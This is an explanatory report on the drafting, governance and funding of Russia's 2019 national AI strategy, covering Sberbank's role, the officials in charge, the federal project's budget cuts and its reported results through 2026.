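# The officials behind Russia's 2019 national AI strategy (Presidential Decree No. 490)

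## Who ordered the strategy, and who wrote it?

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's first national plan for AI, the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030, on 10 October 2019 by Decree No. 490. Its 59 paragraphs cover research, software, data, hardware, training and regulation, and nearly all of them concern the civilian economy and public services. Russia was fairly late to adopt such a strategy, and Nocetti (2020), in *The Outsider*, counts it as the thirtieth country to do so. Much of the drafting fell, unusually, to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which was 52 percent state-owned.

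### Decrees, programmes and passports

A Russian president can issue a decree without a vote in parliament, and it binds the whole country as long as it does not contradict the constitution or a federal law. In Decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), President Putin approved the attached strategy. He also ordered the government to add a federal project on AI to the national Digital Economy programme by 15 December 2019, report to him every year on progress, and provide money in the federal budgets for 2020 to 2030.

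The strategy, unlike the decree that contains it, is a planning document. It is based on a 2014 strategic planning law, which governs documents that set goals for the state. Under paragraph 3, ministries, regions and state-owned companies must base their own AI programmes on the strategy, but it contains no penalties and few directly enforceable rules. *Правовые аспекты реализации национальной стратегии развития искусственного интеллекта до 2030 года* (2019), a Russian law-journal article on the strategy's legal aspects, places Russia among the countries that rely mainly on planning documents and only minimally on directly binding rules.

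The strategy is funded through lower-level documents. In May 2018 Putin issued decrees setting national goals for 2024, such as raising life expectancy to 78 and halving poverty. As Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2021) explain in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the government set up large spending programmes called national projects to meet these goals, including the Digital Economy programme. Each national project consists of federal projects with their own managers, yearly targets and funds, all set out in an official document called a passport. For example, a line in the strategy about training more specialists had no budget until a passport turned it into a number of graduates per year.

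Four men were most important to the 2019 strategy. Putin ordered and signed it. German Gref, a former economy minister, had run Sberbank since 2007. Maxim Akimov was the deputy prime minister responsible for the digital economy, and Maxim Oreshkin headed the Ministry of Economic Development. The ministry for digital development and communications (Minkomsvyaz) oversaw the whole Digital Economy programme.

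### From a military plan to a presidential order

The first attempt at a national AI plan came from the armed forces. In March 2018 the Ministry of Defence held a conference on AI with the Russian Academy of Sciences, and a ten-point list followed. In *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15*, Bendett (2019) attributes the list to the ministry, the academy and the Advanced Research Foundation, which he compares to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their proposals included a consortium on AI and big data, a national AI centre, a state system of AI training, a laboratory at the ministry's new research campus in Anapa on the Black Sea, AI war games and an annual conference.

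The ten points were never an official document. Bendett (2019), in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy*, describes them as guiding principles for the people who had attended. Their influence on the strategy looks modest. The text signed in 2019 includes training and technical standards, but so does almost any country's AI plan. It leaves out the war games, the Anapa laboratory and the national centre. Petrella and colleagues also note that the ten points included no information on partnerships with private companies.

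Putin gave his own order in January 2019. On 15 January he met the supervisory board of the Agency for Strategic Initiatives, a government body that promotes new projects, and later that month he approved a list of instructions from the meeting. In one of them, which Bendett quotes from the state news agency TASS, he told the government to develop "approaches" to a national AI strategy "with the participation of Sberbank of Russia and other interested organizations" and to submit proposals by 25 February. The government was formally responsible for the work, but Sberbank was the only company with a named role from the first order onwards.

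On 20 February Putin told the Federal Assembly, Russia's parliament, that the country needed a large national programme in AI. On 27 February he set a new deadline of 15 June, this time for the strategy itself rather than proposals for one.

Although Sberbank is a bank, it had a good deal of technology in-house by then, including an IT subsidiary dating from 2011, and many Russians credited Gref with turning a sclerotic Soviet institution into an efficient one. Petrella and colleagues add a political explanation for the choice. Yandex, the largest Russian technology company, had been in open conflict with the Kremlin, while Sberbank was loyal. They also conjecture that some officials may have wanted to keep the military and the security services from controlling AI investment. Their evidence about Rostec, the state defence conglomerate, is firmer. When the government invited bids to draft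 plans for a set of digital technologies under the Digital Economy programme, Rostec's subsidiaries applied for several, including 5G, blockchain and quantum technology, but not for AI. Sberbank got the AI plan, so for part of 2019 it was drafting two AI documents for the state at once.

### School 21 and the summer

On 30 May 2019 Putin held a meeting on AI at School 21 in Moscow, a training centre for programmers that the state and Sberbank founded together. According to Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019), he asked for retraining programmes, more public and private money, protection of intellectual property, and new legislation that would also secure citizens' rights and safety. He called on Russian companies to join in and offered to talk personally to any that hesitated. He also repeated his line that whoever gains a monopoly in AI will rule the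 world. He concluded from this, according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, that Russia must have "technological sovereignty" in AI and needed universal solutions as well as algorithms for narrow tasks.

Much of this is in the signed strategy. Technological sovereignty became one of its basic principles. TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019) reports Putin's request for new mathematical methods, some of them modelled on the human brain, and the strategy has corresponding paragraphs on basic research and on brain-like computer hardware. But a draft already existed. Igor Kalyaev, a member of the Academy of Sciences who chaired a national council on research priorities in computing and AI, states in Kalyaev (2019), *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence"), that the drafters presented it to the president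 that same day. Putin may therefore just as well have taken these points from the draft as dictated them to the drafters.

At the meeting, Akimov promised Putin a separate federal project on AI by October and put its cost at up to 90 billion roubles over six years.

Gref set out his own ambitions three days later, on state television. He said he would not dare to talk about first place, which he called an unresolvable task for now, but that a place among the top five nations was "quite realistic". He argued that only five countries, Russia among them, had the main elements of their own digital infrastructure, such as a search engine and social networks that dominate the home market (TASS's *Russia may rank among top 5 leaders in Artificial Intellect sphere* (2019) lists the other four as the United States, China, Japan and South Korea). This is weak support for his forecast, since a popular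 search engine is little evidence of a country's strength in research or chips. Still, the signed strategy is closer to Gref's modesty than to Putin's talk of ruling the world. Its aim in paragraph 17 is to enter "the group of world leaders", with no rank specified.

In June Putin said at the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that he might sign a decree on the strategy. He cited a forecast that the world market for AI products would grow almost seventeenfold by 2024, to roughly $500 billion. The signed text has a much lower forecast, with the market growing from $21.5 billion in 2018 to almost $140 billion in 2024. Either someone revised the numbers over the summer or the drafters relied on other experts.

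The 15 June deadline passed without a signed strategy. In July the government concluded a separate agreement of intent with Sberbank on developing AI. The newspaper Vedomosti reported the same month that Sberbank was bringing the strategy's developers together. Based on that report, Petrella and colleagues name Yandex, the internet company Mail.ru Group and the oil producer Gazprom Neft as contributors. A version went to Putin for review during the summer, and Russian news sites obtained it.

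By August, Gref's position was strong enough that Gaaze (2019) predicted, in *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, that he would become the country's "AI national commercial director". The column discusses a plan for Sberbank and the city of Moscow to run data experiments together, under a council that included Gref, Akimov, the mayor and two senior Kremlin officials, Sergei Kiriyenko and Andrei Belousov. Gaaze suspected that the Kremlin wanted the data to target voters, but his column is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that this motive shaped the national strategy.

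Putin signed the decree on Thursday 10 October, almost four months after the deadline he had set. It appeared on the official legal website the next day, as TASS's *Putin approves National Strategy for AI until 2030* (2019) reported.

### What changed between the draft and the signed text

Two accounts of the draft help show how the text changed. *Sneak Preview* (Bendett, 2019) summarises the draft from Russian press coverage, while Kalyaev's article of 8 July quotes it directly. The two accounts may describe different versions, so they are more reliable for the general direction of the changes than for any single phrase.

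| Subject | Draft | Source for the draft | Signed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in schools | At least half of schools use AI to tailor teaching to each child | Bendett | Tailored teaching, automated assessment and early spotting of gifted children, with no number |
| Specialists' pay | Income on a par with the top ten countries | Bendett | "Competitive" pay; a "high salary level" by 2024 |
| Use of AI by larger companies and public bodies | 10 percent by 2024, 20 percent by 2030 | Kalyaev | An increase in the number of users |
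| Russian AI chips | Close to the world leaders in speed and energy efficiency | Kalyaev | "Not inferior" to global equivalents by 2024 |
| Supercomputer centres for AI | None | Kalyaev | High-performance data centres by 2024; centres running on Russian chips by 2030 |

Most of the numbers disappeared from the signed strategy, as did some specific promises that Bendett lists, such as a free second master's degree in AI data analysis. Tax incentives for private investors became just "incentives". Paragraph 56 requires the government to set target values for 2024 and 2030 in a later action plan, with the participation of an association of AI companies and research organisations. This took the figures out of a text that only the president could amend and left them to officials and the companies themselves.

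On chips, by contrast, the final version moved further from what Kalyaev wanted. He had thought even the draft's wording unrealistic, because Russian factories were working at 65 to 90 nanometres (a measure of the size of a chip's features; smaller is better) while foreign ones were already at 12 to 14. Sanctions made it difficult to have the chips made abroad, and chips made there could hardly be called Russian. He wanted any such target tied to building modern production lines in Russia. The final version includes state support for chip design and prototype production but no target for production lines, and its promise on chips is bolder than the one he had criticised.

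He fared better on supercomputers. He had complained that the draft did not mention them, at a time when Russia's fastest machine ranked 93rd in the world, and the signed text mentions data centres in three places. It also mentions robotics, which he had listed as another omission.

### The washing-machine objection

Academy of Sciences researchers had a more basic complaint, that the draft defined AI incorrectly. Bendett mentions this briefly, along with their objections that the draft defined "data exchange" unclearly and gave imprecise directives on training teachers. Kalyaev gives the full argument, though he thought the draft was solid overall.

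The draft defined AI as a set of technical and software solutions whose results match or exceed those of human intellectual activity, and which solve applied problems using big data. Kalyaev objected that nobody had said how to measure the match. A washing machine would count as AI, because doing laundry takes some thought as well as effort and the machine does it at least as well as a person. He also objected that the reference to big data excluded an obvious example of AI, Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it needed only the position of the pieces on the board.

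He admitted that this could look like nitpicking, but he pressed the point because the same draft set a target for 10 percent of larger organisations to be using AI by 2024. If a washing machine qualified as AI, officials could easily meet the target by counting washing machines.

The signed version defines AI differently, as a group of technologies that can imitate people's cognitive functions, including learning on their own and finding solutions "without a predetermined algorithm", and whose results on specific tasks are "at least comparable" to those of the human intellect. It no longer mentions big data. The new requirement about cognitive functions excludes the washing machine, at least on any sensible reading. But there is still no way to measure "at least comparable", so the part of Kalyaev's first objection about measurement still applies, and an agency keen to report success could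 still call ordinary software AI.

Deep Blue remains a doubtful case, but for a new reason. Paragraph 6 of the strategy treats expert systems, which follow rules written by people, as a forerunner of AI, and dates the emergence of AI to machine learning. Deep Blue mostly searched through moves using hand-written rules, so it fits that account badly.

The phrase about a predetermined algorithm is close to Kalyaev's proposal to define AI as the ability of artificial systems to solve intellectual problems for which no solution algorithm exists. He concluded that nothing people currently call AI qualifies as AI, since every computer program runs on an algorithm. The strategy's drafters plainly did not accept that conclusion. It is unknown whether they took the phrase from him or arrived at it separately.

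### Who held the pen

Accounts of who wrote the strategy differ, partly because they describe different stages. Bendett reports that Putin ordered Sberbank in May to combine the ideas in circulation, and both he and Nocetti say the bank prepared the draft. Petrella and colleagues write that officials gave Sberbank the task and that other companies reportedly contributed. Kalyaev names the digital ministry and Sberbank as joint authors.

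However, the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a notice posted that December, lists "formulation and approval" of the strategy first among the ministry's own tasks for the year and marks it "completed". Read literally, this is a claim to have written the strategy, but a weak one. The ministry could not have approved the strategy, because Putin did that by decree. The next completed task, creating an AI subcommittee, was an act of the government as a whole. The list seems to record work that the ministry had to get done, regardless of who wrote the strategy.

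The ministry's own officials credited the companies at the time. Oksana Tarasenko, Oreshkin's deputy, said in her October 2019 slides, *Искусственный интеллект* (Tarasenko 2019), that a group of leading AI players had taken an active part in writing the strategy. She had no obvious reason to play down her ministry's share. In 2020 she said on the investment site Invest in Regions that "we" had been able to study other countries' best practices before developing a strategy, but she was comparing Russia with other states, so "we" most likely means the country rather than the ministry.

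Most likely, Sberbank was the main drafter, the digital ministry worked with it on the version Putin saw in May, and other large companies contributed something. Kalyaev's account deserves the most weight because he was writing within weeks of the May meeting and could quote from the draft. The later foreign studies agree with him about Sberbank, but they rely on Russian press reports and so are not fully independent confirmation. The evidence suggests that the economy ministry had a part in getting the strategy approved, but not that it helped write it.

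Gref is the only person at Sberbank whom these accounts link to the strategy by name, and he did not publicly claim it as his own work. At a Sberbank-backed AI conference in November 2019, he described the strategy as adopted by Putin and the government, according to remarks carried by Invest in Regions. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, chaired a discussion at the same conference and often spoke publicly about AI, but nothing links him to the drafting. Revisions between July and October removed most of the numbers and expanded the promise on chips, but it is not known who made them.

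## Who was put in charge of carrying it out?

Decree No. 490 put the government in charge of carrying out the strategy. Neither the decree nor the strategy mentions Sberbank, which had done most of the drafting. Within seven weeks, though, the government had made Gref joint chairman of the committee that coordinated the work.

### From the president down

Putin kept final authority over the strategy. Decree No. 490 requires a yearly report to him, and only he can amend the strategy. Paragraph 59 provides for an amendment every three years, so the first was due in October 2022, but he didn't sign it until February 2024.

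Below him, the government's commission on digital development is responsible under paragraph 53 for coordinating everyone involved, from ministries and regions to state companies and universities. Its strongest means of control was approving the AI project's passport, the official document that sets out the project's plan. The commission's presidium, a smaller group within it, approved the passport for 2021 to 2024, *Паспорт федерального проекта «Искусственный интеллект»* (2020), on 27 August 2020, more than eight months after the deadline in Putin's decree.

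Paragraph 54 calls for an association of organisations that develop or use AI, through which business and science would have a role in carrying out the strategy. The association could not approve spending, but it was to help the government set the missing target values, take part in choosing the methods for calculating results, and contribute to the report that reviews progress before each amendment.

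The day-to-day work went to the Ministry of Economic Development. In a December 2019 notice, the ministry described itself as the authority responsible for developing the federal project and for coordinating a separate roadmap, which Sberbank was to prepare. The passport also gave it some control over other ministries. The science ministry had to report to the government each year on AI research, and the education ministry on AI in schools, and both had to clear their reports with the economy ministry first.

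An "expertise centre", funded by a state subsidy, was to monitor both the project and the strategy, help update the action plan, and devise methods for calculating seven of the project's indicators, then calculate them. It reported every year to the economy ministry, which ran the project, so the arrangement was sensible for keeping the ministry informed but weak for outside scrutiny.

### The officials

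When the whole government changed in January 2020, Maxim Reshetnikov replaced Oreshkin as economy minister, and Dmitry Chernyshenko replaced Akimov as the deputy prime minister responsible for digital matters.

The passport of August 2020 names three people, none of them from Sberbank. Chernyshenko was the project's curator, the cabinet member responsible for it. Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy economy minister, was its head. Rustam Tikhonov, who directed the same ministry's department of strategic development and innovation, was its administrator.

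Gref's formal position was on the AI subcommittee, which the government created under the digital development commission by Resolution No. 1500 of 23 November 2019. According to the ministry's notice, the subcommittee was to consider proposals on AI, coordinate the federal project, help implement the roadmap and carry out the government's agreements with Sberbank and with the Russian Direct Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund. These tasks did not include approving a budget, but Gref had to be consulted on any proposal that needed to go through the subcommittee.

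The notice lists Reshetnikov as the other chairman, which cannot be right for 2019. The page is dated 4 December 2019, more than a month before he became minister. Invest in Regions reported that Oreshkin spoke as economy minister that November at AI Journey, the Sberbank-backed conference in Moscow. The ministry probably changed the name on the page after the reshuffle and left the rest alone, since the text still describes the approval of the federal project as planned for December 2019. The seat seems to have gone with the post of minister, in which case Oreshkin was the first to share the chair with Gref.

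### Sberbank's other roles

Besides its position on the subcommittee, Sberbank had a July 2019 agreement of intent with the government, under which it would prepare a roadmap for AI as a "high-tech field" and the government would approve it. The wealth fund had a separate agreement, under which it would work with foreign partners to help bring investment into Russian AI companies. The roadmap was to combine the results of the federal project with Sberbank's and the fund's own measures. It therefore covered both a public spending project and the investment plans of Sberbank, which wrote the first draft.

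At AI Journey in November 2019, Sberbank, Yandex, Mail.ru Group, the mobile operator MTS, Gazprom Neft and the wealth fund announced that they had agreed to form the AI Alliance. bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019), which drew on Russian press reports, described a public-private partnership supervised by the economy ministry, with the fund in charge of financing and of selling the results abroad. Gref promised that the Alliance would help implement the national strategy.

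The Alliance looks like the association called for in paragraph 54. But that association was meant to coordinate scientific organisations as well as businesses, and the Alliance's six founders were five large companies and an investment fund. If the Alliance did fill this role, Sberbank could influence the strategy's targets through it as well as through the subcommittee.

*Sberbank presents artificial intelligence development prospects* (2020), a trade-press article, calls the bank "the federal AI competence center". The article reads much like the bank's own publicity and does not list any powers that come with the title. The passport's entry on the expertise centre, which is easily confused with the competence center, does not mention Sberbank. The safest reading is that the bank advised on the project and prepared plans for it but had no authority to decide on them.

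Advice of this kind continued well after the strategy was signed. HSE University, a large state university in Moscow, worked with the bank on a study forecasting which lines of AI research would matter. Officials and experts discussed the early results at a session of the government's coordination centre, which Chernyshenko headed, and the findings were to feed into a single state programme for AI research.

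The economy ministry also wanted to open a "centre for the fourth industrial revolution" in 2020, "based on the Sberbank PJSC platform". The notice's wording suggests that the bank would host the centre, either on its premises or in some looser sense. The centre's work on robotics would include drafting regulatory documents. If it had opened on those terms, Sberbank would have hosted people writing rules for the robots and AI services it had to sell.

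### Did this fit the strategy's own rule on competition?

Paragraph 19 sets out principles that everyone carrying out the strategy must observe, including support for competition. This principle calls for "the development of market relations" and forbids actions "aimed at the restriction of competition" between Russian organisations working on AI.

Sberbank was one of those organisations, and its supercomputer, cloud business and AI products left it well placed to profit from the strategy. At a conference in November 2019, it unveiled Christofari, then Russia's most powerful supercomputer, which it had built with the American chip company Nvidia. It planned to rent out capacity from December. The strategy, signed in October, called for state support for high-performance data centres, cheaper access to them for developers and scientists, more demand for AI from public bodies, and the predominant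 use of Russian technology. At the same conference, Anton Kobyakov, an adviser to Putin, promised support for "leading Russian companies" with innovative AI projects.

The subcommittee's duty to carry out the government's agreement with Sberbank was awkward because Gref ran the bank and was also joint chairman of the subcommittee, which was supposed to act on the state's behalf. The strategy has no rule requiring members to step aside when their own company's business comes up.

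Still, it is hard to call this a breach of paragraph 19, which bans actions *aimed* at restricting competition. Taking a seat on a committee is not obviously such an action, and there is no evidence here that Sberbank used its position to shut out a rival. Its two most obvious competitors in AI, Yandex and Mail.ru, were founding members of the Alliance. The government had to approve the roadmap, and officials managed the project. Under the passport, Sberbank did not hand out the main business grants either. Small companies were to apply to a state fund for innovative small firms, and customers testing AI in their industries were to apply to the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports technology projects. Smaller companies and universities had a forum in the AI working group of Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation. АНО «Цифровая экономика» (2024) states that the group was originally set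 up to give expert support to the federal project, and that business and universities used it to express their views.

These checks limited what Sberbank could take directly, but did much less to limit its influence over the agenda. A small developer could argue in a working group, while Gref could help decide which proposals went forward, what the roadmap contained and, through the Alliance, perhaps how the state measured success. Paragraph 16 of the strategy says that a few leading companies on the world market are building barriers against everyone else. The drafters evidently understood the danger, but they wrote no comparable safeguard for the domestic market.

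### Why rely on a state bank at all?

The practical case for the arrangement is that Russia had few alternatives. According to Petrella and colleagues, the country had a poor climate for investment and innovation, few technology start-ups and too few computing graduates, and it was steadily losing specialists to better-paid jobs abroad. Government spending on AI was small, and foreign investors were wary of sanctions. In their account, the state had to rely on large existing firms. Among these, Rostec was investing little in AI, and Yandex was out of favour.

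The gas company Gazprom had little reason to invest either, because Kremlin favours already protected it from competitors. This explains why the job did not go to Gazprom. But if political favour reduces a company's need to innovate, giving Sberbank a privileged place in AI policy risked having the same effect on Sberbank.

So far the bank's spending suggests otherwise. Gref put Sberbank's AI investment at just over 100 billion roubles in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, with 350 billion planned for 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). Each yearly sum exceeds Akimov's 2019 estimate for the entire federal project. Gref argued that only fairly large companies could afford to develop and train models. He also said that generative AI, which was receiving nearly all this money, was not yet paying for itself, though he credited AI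 as a whole with 1.4 trillion roubles of income for the bank over 2024 and 2025.

These are the chief executive's own figures, and they aren't enough to tell whether a more open arrangement would have produced a better industry. They do make a serious Russian AI policy without Sberbank hard to imagine. But the government could have had the largest investor's money, engineers and advice without making its chief executive joint chairman, since a minister could have chaired alone.

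### Who holds these roles now?

On 6 March 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved the members of a subcommittee on developing and introducing AI, with Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as its sole head. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists ministers, the governor of the Moscow region and representatives of the security service and the city of Moscow, among others, but not Gref. The subcommittee sets priorities for the use of AI, develops criteria for what counts as a Russian model, and plans data centres and state support. Grigorenko already had a coordinating role, as the government had put him in charge of a new centre for spreading successful AI projects a year earlier, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025).

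Gref instead sits on a higher body, the presidential commission on AI that Putin created on 26 February 2026. Its joint chairmen are Grigorenko and Oreshkin, who was by then deputy chief of the president's staff. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists Gref as a member alongside Reshetnikov, the digital development minister Maksut Shadayev, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov, the head of the FSB security service and the former Yandex executive Tigran Khudaverdyan, among others. The commission coordinates the ministries, the central bank and the regions. TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development* reported that it also works on measures to secure Russia's "technological leadership", from basic models and chips to electricity for data centres.

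The commission first met on 15 May 2026. The Kremlin's account, *Заседание Комиссии по вопросам развития технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2026), traces its creation to an order Putin gave after the AI Journey conference of November 2025. The members discussed selling Russian AI abroad and a national plan for introducing AI across the economy and government in 2027–2030. The same account ranks the products of Sberbank and Yandex among the best in the world. That judgement is worth little from a body that includes Sberbank's chief executive, Gref. He also took part in the second meeting on 15 July, as photographs in President of Russia's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show.

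The economy ministry has meanwhile lost influence to the Ministry of Digital Development, the successor to Minkomsvyaz. The Digital Economy programme ended in 2024, and the AI project continued under a new national project called Data Economy. In July 2026 Samusenko reported in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that draft amendments would give the digital ministry formal powers over AI to carry out the federal project (*Минцифры наделяется полномочиями по развитию искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). The ministry would help make policy and regulation, and would coordinate the use of AI in government and key industries. By October it had a separate AI department under Deputy Minister Grigory Borisenko, according to Vedomosti's *Минцифры выделило ИИ и большие данные в два отдельных департамента* (2026).

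The digital ministry therefore most likely runs the project now, but it is less certain that it has done so since January 2025. Its powers were drafted a year and a half later, which suggests that either the handover was gradual or the ministry was running the project before it had the legal basis to do so.

In October 2026 Grigorenko left the government, and Gref proposed him as a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. The bank's supervisory board agreed in November, subject to the central bank's consent. Kommersant's *Набсовет Сбербанка одобрил назначение Дмитрия Григоренко зампредом правления* (2026) reported that he would handle the bank's relations with the federal and regional governments, including on the use of AI in the public sector. Until a few weeks earlier he had headed the state's side of that relationship. The conflict of interest in 2019 came from a banker helping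 to chair a government committee, whereas Grigorenko's move raises the concern that an official overseeing Sberbank's business with the state may expect a job at the bank later. There is no sign that this prospect influenced his decisions.

Chernyshenko, the project's curator in 2020, took over most of Grigorenko's AI posts. On 18 November, Prime's *Чернышенко будет курировать нацпроект «Экономика данных»* (2026) reported that he would oversee the Data Economy project and its federal projects. Eight days later, Putin made him co-chairman of the presidential commission with Oreshkin, according to Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026) reported the same day that he had also become head of the government's AI subcommittee and chairman of the digital development commission's presidium, which had approved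 the original passport.

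## What did the federal project promise, and what did it deliver?

The strategy contains almost no numbers for judging its success. Paragraph 24 lists six objectives: research, software, data, hardware, skilled people and public awareness, and regulation. Later paragraphs set goals for 2024 and 2030, nearly all without figures. For example, the number of people with AI expertise must be "significantly increased" by 2024, in the translation published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Within three weeks of the signing, CSET (2019) pointed out that the strategy had no budget or enforcement mechanisms and that its metrics were vague.

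Paragraph 56 left it to the government to set the target values. Many of them first appeared in the federal project's passport in August 2020. The passport scheduled the action plan, which was to contain all the target values, for 2021.

The last column of this table adds up the passport's budget lines for each objective.

| Objective | Goal for 2024 | Goal for 2030 | Project budget, 2021–2024 (roubles) |
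|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Significantly more papers, citations, registered results and applied solutions | None | 7.4 billion |
| Software | Russian open-source libraries in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the world market | 18.2 billion |
| Data | Datasets available to Russian organisations on public platforms | Enough data for all urgent AI tasks | None |
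| Hardware | Data centres; processors "not inferior" to global equivalents | Russian processors in wide use at home and abroad | 6.9 billion |
| People and awareness | Significantly more specialists; high salaries | No shortage of specialists; leading universities | 3.5 billion |
| Regulation | The legal conditions needed for the strategy | A flexible system that protects the public and encourages AI | 0.2 billion |

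Data has no separate budget because the project's passport groups it with the introduction of AI in ministries and industries. The budget table shows dashes instead of sums for this combined heading, and the other headings account for all of the project's 36.3 billion roubles.

### Late, and two thirds smaller

The passport came more than eight months late, and the project did not formally begin until 1 January 2021, which left four years to reach the goals for 2024. Even then, the government could not distribute much of the money until it had issued rules for doing so. It issued the rules for small-business grants on 27 March 2021 and those for pilot projects and retraining courses in late May, according to the economy ministry's Order No. 407 (2021).

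Meanwhile the budget shrank. Akimov's estimate of 90 billion roubles (about $1.3 billion, by TASS's conversion) had first grown, by early 2020, into a plan for 125 billion by the end of 2024, including 89.7 billion from the federal budget. On 13 August Maxim Parshin, a deputy minister at Minkomsvyaz, sent other ministries much lower figures of 27.7 billion in total and 22.4 billion from the budget, which Kommersant's *Искусственно раздутый интеллект* (2020) ("Artificially Inflated Intelligence") published. Two weeks later the passport raised the total to 36.3 billion, including 29.4 billion from the federal budget, still only a third of the federal money planned at the start of the year.

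Kommersant's sources disagreed about whether funding had been cut. A Sberbank presentation seen by the newspaper described reduced funding for every measure, with some measures merged and others moved to the budgets of ministries and other federal projects. A person familiar with the budgeting denied that this was a cut, saying that the 22.4 billion was only the "central part" of the money, that ministries would pay for the rest from their own digital budgets, and that the total might exceed the original plan. Outside experts mentioned the pandemic, which had given the government more urgent things to pay for. Another source blamed disagreements between ministries for the delay in approving the document.

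The passport supports part of the denial. It gives ministries and agencies long lists of AI work to fund from their own digital programmes. But it has no sums for this work, so it offers no way to check whether they made up the missing 60 billion roubles or spent almost nothing. Some of the boldest targets for 2024 are in this part of the document:

- 20 AI-based medical products and services, each in use at more than 60 percent of public medical organisations
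- AI in a quarter of manufacturing processes
- 5,000 driverless vehicles

A ministry can drop a promise to spend from its existing budget much more easily than it can ignore a dedicated budget line, so it seems right to treat the cut as real, even if ministries later covered some of it.

Large AI companies did not seem worried about the cut. ABBYY Russia, a software developer, told the trade magazine CRN that it paid for product development itself, and the speech-technology group TsRT expected no change to its plans (*Пострадает ли канал продаж*, 2020). Nikolai Legkodimov of the consultancy KPMG told Kommersant that subsidies could even slow progress, because companies would develop "technologies for obtaining state funding" instead of AI. The cut probably mattered more to small firms and universities, which had less money of their own.

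### What the money was for

Four budget lines made up 84 percent of the total. The largest, at 10.3 billion roubles, was for at least 50 pilot projects in which customers would test AI in their own industries. Almost half of that money was to come from outside the state budget. Research centres were to receive 7.3 billion, small firms and open-source developers 7.1 billion, and developers of specialised AI hardware 6 billion. Training for pupils, teachers, students and specialists came to only 2.2 billion.

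The research money went to six of 36 applicants. A working group of 16 experts under Chernyshenko chose Skoltech, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, Innopolis University, ITMO and HSE, according to RUSSOFT's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million*. Each could receive up to 1 billion roubles from the state through 2024. In return, the passport required the centres to publish a combined 90 papers at top conferences and 90 in leading journals.

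The passport has six indicators for the project as a whole. The number of Russian papers at top-ranked AI conferences was to rise from 33 in 2019 to 90 in 2024, and the number of specialists trained each year from 650 to 4,241. The state was to support 1,199 AI companies by the end of 2024, every federal agency was to be introducing AI, and the "AI community" was to double. The last indicator, satisfaction with working conditions in Russia, has no target.

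The target for specialists is less ambitious than it looks. For 2021 to 2023, it is the 2019 figure of 650 plus the number of people due to complete state-funded retraining courses. The 2024 target also includes 2,000 graduates of new master's programmes. All the growth planned before 2024 therefore came from retraining courses, which are useful but do not produce the "highly qualified specialists" the strategy called for by 2030.

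The target for the number of companies receiving support also rose, from 255 in a draft published on 19 August 2020 to 1,199 in the passport approved eight days later. The federal budget grew by less than a third in the same month, so extra money alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The final number is the sum of 569 small firms with grants, 580 projects in an accelerator (a short programme of help for new businesses) and the 50 pilots.

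### From world-class processors to three niche systems

The hardware objective shows how far a goal could shrink on its way into the budget. Under paragraph 43 of the strategy, Russia was to have processors by 2024 that matched global equivalents in speed and energy efficiency. The passport instead required:

- two rounds of market research, in 2021 and 2023, to find promising niches (110 million roubles)
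- a shared centre where companies could design and test AI hardware, with ten companies using it each year (800 million roubles)
- at least three "competitive" niche systems, combining hardware and software, by 2024 (6 billion roubles)

The passport does not define "competitive" or set a required speed or energy efficiency. A specialised system for a narrow task, perhaps built around foreign chips, could meet the target without bringing Russia closer to a world-class processor. The passport also has no budget line for the high-performance data centres that the strategy promised for the same year.

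The smaller target was much more realistic. Kalyaev had explained in 2019 why Russian factories could not make processors of this standard, and 6 billion roubles over four years would not have changed that. But officials lowered the target only in the passport, and the strategy Putin had signed still promised processors as good as any in the world by 2024.

### What the project delivered

According to official figures, the project beat most of its research and training targets. The publication figures come from the science ministry's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения*. The others come from Komissarova (2025), *Оценка эффективности реализации приоритетного национального проекта*, a student conference paper that cites the state statistics system. Her percentage columns are wrong, apparently copied from another table, but her planned figures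 match the project's passport.

| Indicator | 2019 | Target for 2024 | Reported for 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at top conferences, per year | 33 | 90 | 111 | Минобрнауки |
| Papers in top-quartile journals, per year | Not given | 90 | 165 | Минобрнауки |
| Russia's h-index in AI | Not given | 56 | 78 | Минобрнауки |
| Specialists trained, per year | 650 | 4,241 | 23,139 | Komissarova |
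| Companies supported, running total | 0 | 1,199 | 1,029 | Komissarova |

(A country has an h-index of 78 if 78 of its papers have at least 78 citations each.)

The conference figures are the most informative because papers must be accepted by reviewers whom the Russian government does not control. The ministry had already reported 83 conference papers for 2023, against a target of 60, in *В 2023 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили плановые значения*.

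Komissarova gives far higher figures for the same indicator, 452 papers in 2023 and 590 in 2024. These are probably running totals since 2021 that she mistakenly compares with yearly targets. If so, Russian researchers published about 150 papers a year in 2021–2023 and 138 in 2024. The state statistics would then show a slight decline in 2024, while the science ministry reports growth of a third. Both sources put Russia above its target.

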